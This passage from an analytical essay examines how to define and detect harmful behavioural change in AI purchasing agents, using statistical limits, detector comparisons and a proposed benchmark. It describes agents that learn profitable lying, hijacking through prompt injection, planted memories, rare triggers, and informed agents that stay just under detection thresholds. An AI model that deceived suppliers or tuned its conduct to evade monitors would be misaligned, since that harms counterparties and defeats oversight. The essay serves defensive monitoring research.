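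For such an agent, the definition should describe harmful conduct in terms of the agent's actions rather than a probability. Suppose 17 consecutive dealings with punctual suppliers include at least seven aggressive ones. Multiplying by 8 seven times and by 0.63 ten times gives about 20,000, so the total must pass 10,000 whatever the order. This guarantee holds even if the agent knows everything about the detector.

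Sharif tries to keep the agent ignorant instead. AEBA forbids the detector's operators from revealing its thresholds to agents, and recommends random sampling and thresholds that vary unpredictably. This would make evasion harder, but an owner who appeals against an alarm will probably want to know the threshold and could pass it on to the agent.

### Which agent to name

An alarm should name an agent, and the definition should limit how often it names the wrong one. The registry might require that at most 5% of the named agents had stayed within their permitted behaviour. The name should refer to a registered identity, so that an owner who replaces the model can't claim that the old agent no longer exists.

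If the suppliers turn hostile and the purchasing agent does the same, both sides become more aggressive. To identify the right one, the registry has to include the suppliers' earlier conduct in $c_t$. The compliance test can handle this because each player's evidence depends only on its own actions in each state, so one player's breach doesn't count against another. A control chart for the whole group can't show which agent is responsible. A separate chart for each agent might, but Helm and colleagues point out that each added chart is another test, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

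### Why the permitted changes are the missing piece

Most of these choices appear in at least one existing method, but very few methods specify which changes an agent may make. Detectors still permit some changes by default, since fixed control limits miss small ones and adaptive limits miss slow ones. A change's size and speed have little to do with its harm, so even a harmless change, such as an agent suddenly becoming more courteous, may set off an alarm.

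Huang and colleagues describe the challenge as telling "legitimate agent adaptation" from "malicious compromise", but their deviation formula measures only how much an agent's behaviour has changed. Their distinction also concerns the cause of a change. An invented quote does a supplier the same harm whether the agent learned to lie or someone hijacked it, so a registry that wants to protect suppliers can define permitted changes by conduct, as $\mathcal{P}$ does. An owner looking for hijackings has to define permitted changes by cause, which conduct alone may not reveal.

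Helm and colleagues avoid the question in their proofs by comparing two versions of the same run. Both have the same chance events and changes in the environment, but in one the sleeper agents never turn hostile, so any difference between the two is the effect of hostile acts. Producing both versions is possible in a simulation, but a live monitor has only one. As Helm and colleagues acknowledge, a shift in a single run may come from honest agents adapting. Without the second version, someone has to decide in advance which shifts are acceptable.

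### A limit on every test

However good the detector, it can separate permitted from harmful changes only as far as the observations differ. Let $P$ give the probability of each possible record after a permitted change, and $Q$ the same after a harmful one. A test raises the alarm on some set $A$ of records. Its chance of a false alarm is $P(A)$, and its chance of missing a harmful change is $1 - Q(A)$. Together they come to

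$$P(A) + 1 - Q(A) = 1 - \big(Q(A) - P(A)\big) \geq 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of records. It is 0 if $P$ and $Q$ are identical and 1 if they never produce the same record. A test that sometimes decides at random can't do better, because its error rates are averages of those of deterministic tests.

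Suppose a port strike has delayed every delivery, so that a permitted change makes 20% of the agent's dealings aggressive and a harmful change makes 40% aggressive. An observer has only the labels of five dealings.

| Aggressive dealings out of five | After the permitted change | After the harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 34.6% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 23.0% |
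| 4 | 0.6% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.0% |

The probability of two or more aggressive dealings is 66% after the harmful change and 26% after the permitted one, so the distance is 0.40 and the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.60. The best test raises the alarm at two or more aggressive dealings. It gives a false alarm after 26% of permitted changes and misses 34% of harmful ones.

More dealings help by lowering the smallest possible sum, which falls to 0.32 after 20 dealings, 0.11 after 50 and 0.03 after 100. The registry reaches 50 dealings in little more than a week, while a single supplier takes about 12 weeks.

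A real detector has to handle every permitted change without knowing which has occurred. Kraft's 1955 theorem covers this case. *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses* (Zhang, Ramdas and Wang, 2023) explains that the relevant distance is between the closest mixtures of the two sets. A mixture here means choosing one of the permitted changes at random and keeping it for the whole record.

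Suppose the definition also permits the agent to retaliate against hostile suppliers, which makes it aggressive in 60% of dealings. If the observer has only the labels, an equal mixture of 20% and 60% looks much like the harmful 40%. Over five dealings, the total variation distance between them is about 0.18, so the worst-case false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least 0.82, compared with 0.60 before retaliation was permitted. Each further permitted change can make detection harder.

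Zhang and colleagues also prove that a suitable e-value exists when the two sets have no distribution in common and each consists of all mixtures of a finite number of distributions. This e-value is valid under every permitted change, and its logarithm is positive on average under every harmful one. That average may be tiny, so detection may still be slow.

### When only outside information helps

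If a permitted and a harmful change produce identical records, the distance between them is zero and the two error probabilities add up to at least 1. An observer could do as well by tossing a coin, however many dealings the records cover.

Suppose suppliers agree to tolerate a rate of 40% for two weeks after an upgrade, while the owner adjusts the new model. A hijacking could produce the same 40% in the same pattern. The registry couldn't tell the two apart from the labels, but it might be able to with a signed notice of the upgrade. If owners send a notice for 95% of upgrades, and 10% of hijackings happen to follow one, the distance between the two cases is at least 0.85. A registry that raises an alarm whenever the rate jumps without a notice will then raise false alarms for 5% of upgrades and miss 10% of hijackings.

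AEBA contains this idea, but Sharif lists only new code, updated dependencies and new model versions as examples of changes that need a notice. The list omits new instructions from the owner and edits to the agent's memory, either of which could make the agent aggressive.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), which proposes a trust layer for networks of agents, goes further and treats a version change as cancelling earlier evidence and requiring new checks. This is safer than excusing any change in behaviour that follows an upgrade notice, but an agent with monthly upgrades would never build up a long baseline.

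The same limit clarifies Helm and colleagues' conjecture that no monitor can avoid the trade-off between learning and security. If learning and hostility can produce the same observations, no monitor can tell them apart, and the conjecture follows. But one monitor can allow permitted changes and detect harmful ones if the definition ensures that the two produce sufficiently different observations. How often the trade-off matters in practice therefore depends on which changes count as permitted and which as harmful, and hardly anyone has written those sets down.

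### What four existing methods specify

The table compares four methods described earlier.

| | Control charts | Compliance test | AEBA | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Agents' answers to fixed questions | Each player's action and the state | Signed log of actions | Success, quality, checks, skill match and lateness of each task |
| Normal behaviour | The group's early or recent past | A stated policy for each state | The last 24 hours, the last 90 days and similar agents | Successful work of good quality |
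| Permitted changes | Open | Any change of state, but none of policy | Open, though some changes need a notice | Open |
| Harmful changes | A shift of any chosen size | One or more alternative policies | Left to each detection rule | An average anomaly score of 0.65 over five tasks |
| False alarms | A rate for each check | A limit on the chance of ever raising one | Open | Measured, with no required limit |
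| Delay | No limit set | An upper bound on the average | Open | Measured, with no required limit |
| Reacting agents | Open | Open | Hidden thresholds, with no guarantee | Open |
| Named agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The compliance test is the most complete, mainly because it assumes that the hardest part, writing a policy for every state, is already done. That policy defines both normal behaviour and permitted changes. However, it does not allow for learning unless its author replaces exact probabilities with limits like those in $\mathcal{P}$.

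AEBA covers the most practical ground, including signed records, identities and revocation. Sharif's August 2026 revision of the draft, which runs until 27 February 2027, still contains no required error rates. Each event gets a deviation score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest deviation seen during the baseline period. An agent with one extreme deviation in that period could therefore get a lower score for the same act than an agent with a steady record. Each operator also chooses how to weight the parts of the score, so two operators could both follow the draft and disagree about the same agent.

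*DART* gives clear numbers, but its anomaly score measures poor work rather than change. An agent that had always been careless would score the same as one that had just become careless. The score also depends on how well the agent's skills match the task, so an honest agent can look slightly more anomalous because of the work it was given.

### Whether a formal definition is worth having

Simpler methods may be enough for many purposes. If a rule forbids the purchasing agent to cite a quote it hasn't received, the first invented quote is a breach, and detecting it requires no baseline or minimum size of change. Some of the experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* said that rules of this kind have a better record in cybersecurity than anomaly detection.

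Crude attacks can be detected without much theory. In Sharif's worked example, an online shop's agent usually makes payments of around $40 and produces eight log entries a minute. After a prompt injection, it repeatedly tries to send $5,000 to an unknown recipient and produces 15 entries in 30 seconds. AEBA's scores would catch this, but a spending limit would too.

Case-by-case review also has evidence in its favour, as Snowflake's experience with flagged sessions shows. No formula would have replaced its reviewers' reading.

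Reviewers can read only a small share of sessions, and how those sessions are chosen already depends on a definition of what is abnormal. If nobody has written that definition down, one reviewer may excuse a rate of 10% and another may suspend the agent for it, and the owner can't know in advance which will happen.

Rules about single acts also fail when the harm lies in repetition. Threatening to take business elsewhere is ordinary bargaining, but making the same threat in 40% of dealings may be bullying. Banning the threat outright would penalise normal conduct, and allowing it would let the change go undetected. A maximum rate would work, but setting one requires the same choices as the formal definition: who counts the threats, in which contexts, over how many dealings, and how many mistakes are acceptable.

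A formal definition can be precise and still cover the wrong behaviour. For example, it might be based on the number of threats the agent makes when the actual change is that the agent has started to pay late. Its limits can also become targets. An owner who knows that 20% aggression towards late suppliers is acceptable might instruct the agent to go right up to that limit.

The purchasing agent's owner and suppliers should probably start with a few absolute rules, because inventing a quote is wrong even once. They need the formal definition for conduct that becomes harmful when it happens often, and reviewers for changes that are in neither the permitted set nor the harmful set.

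### A test set that would measure progress

Existing tests provide little evidence about an agent that turns aggressive after a long good record. In *DART*'s main test and in the streams of restaurant reviews and bird photographs described earlier, the change comes after at most 50 steps. Abbasi and colleagues audited evaluations of hijacking detectors and found that none tested rare attacks.

A better test set would contain long records, each covering one agent over about 2,000 dealings, which is a year of business for the purchasing agent. Each record would include the context of every dealing and the dates of changes to the model, instructions and memory. The builders would hide those dates from some detectors and show them to others, to measure how much outside information helps.

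Many records should contain no change. Others should contain harmless changes, such as a new model that bargains differently but honestly, a wave of late deliveries, or an owner who starts to sit in on negotiations. The harmful changes should include planted memories, hijackings, lying that the agent has learned is profitable, and upgrades that make it dishonest. Some should come after 100 dealings and others after 1,900. Some should be gradual, and a few should depend on a rare trigger, such as an order above $100,000.

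The people who decide which changes are harmful should come from both sides of the bargain, because an owner and a supplier may disagree about whether hard bargaining is harmful. Where they can't agree, the builders should report the case separately instead of classifying it as harmful or harmless.

The data should deliberately include some harmless and harmful records that are identical in everything the detector receives. By the limit above, no method can legitimately separate them. If a detector does, it is relying on an accident of how the data was made, like the token "2026" that identified benign sessions in AgentDrift.

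The set would have to be large. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false alarms are at least 10,000 dealings apart on average, the builders would have to run it through about 30,000 dealings without a false alarm, which takes 15 records for each kind of harmless change. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of one kind of harmful change, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. With eight kinds of each, the builders would need nearly 600 records and about 1.2 million dealings. They could save money by using a simple program instead of a language model for the uneventful stretches, much as Helm and colleagues did in their repeated simulations. They would first have to check that detectors couldn't tell the program from the language model.

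The results should include the number of false alarms per 10,000 dealings for each kind of harmless change, the delay and the harm done before each correct alarm, and how often the detector named the wrong agent. The builders should publish the raw counts, because harmful changes will be far more common in the test set than in real markets. With these counts, a registry could work out how many of its own alarms would be correct.

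A final round should give attackers the detector's rules and let them adjust the agent's behaviour to evade it. Helm and colleagues suspect that every fixed monitor can be evaded by some strategy, and that every fixed strategy can be caught by some monitor. They have proved only part of the first claim, for adaptive charts. Repeated rounds of attack and repair would show how aggressive an informed agent can be without being detected, and whether that limit falls as detectors improve.
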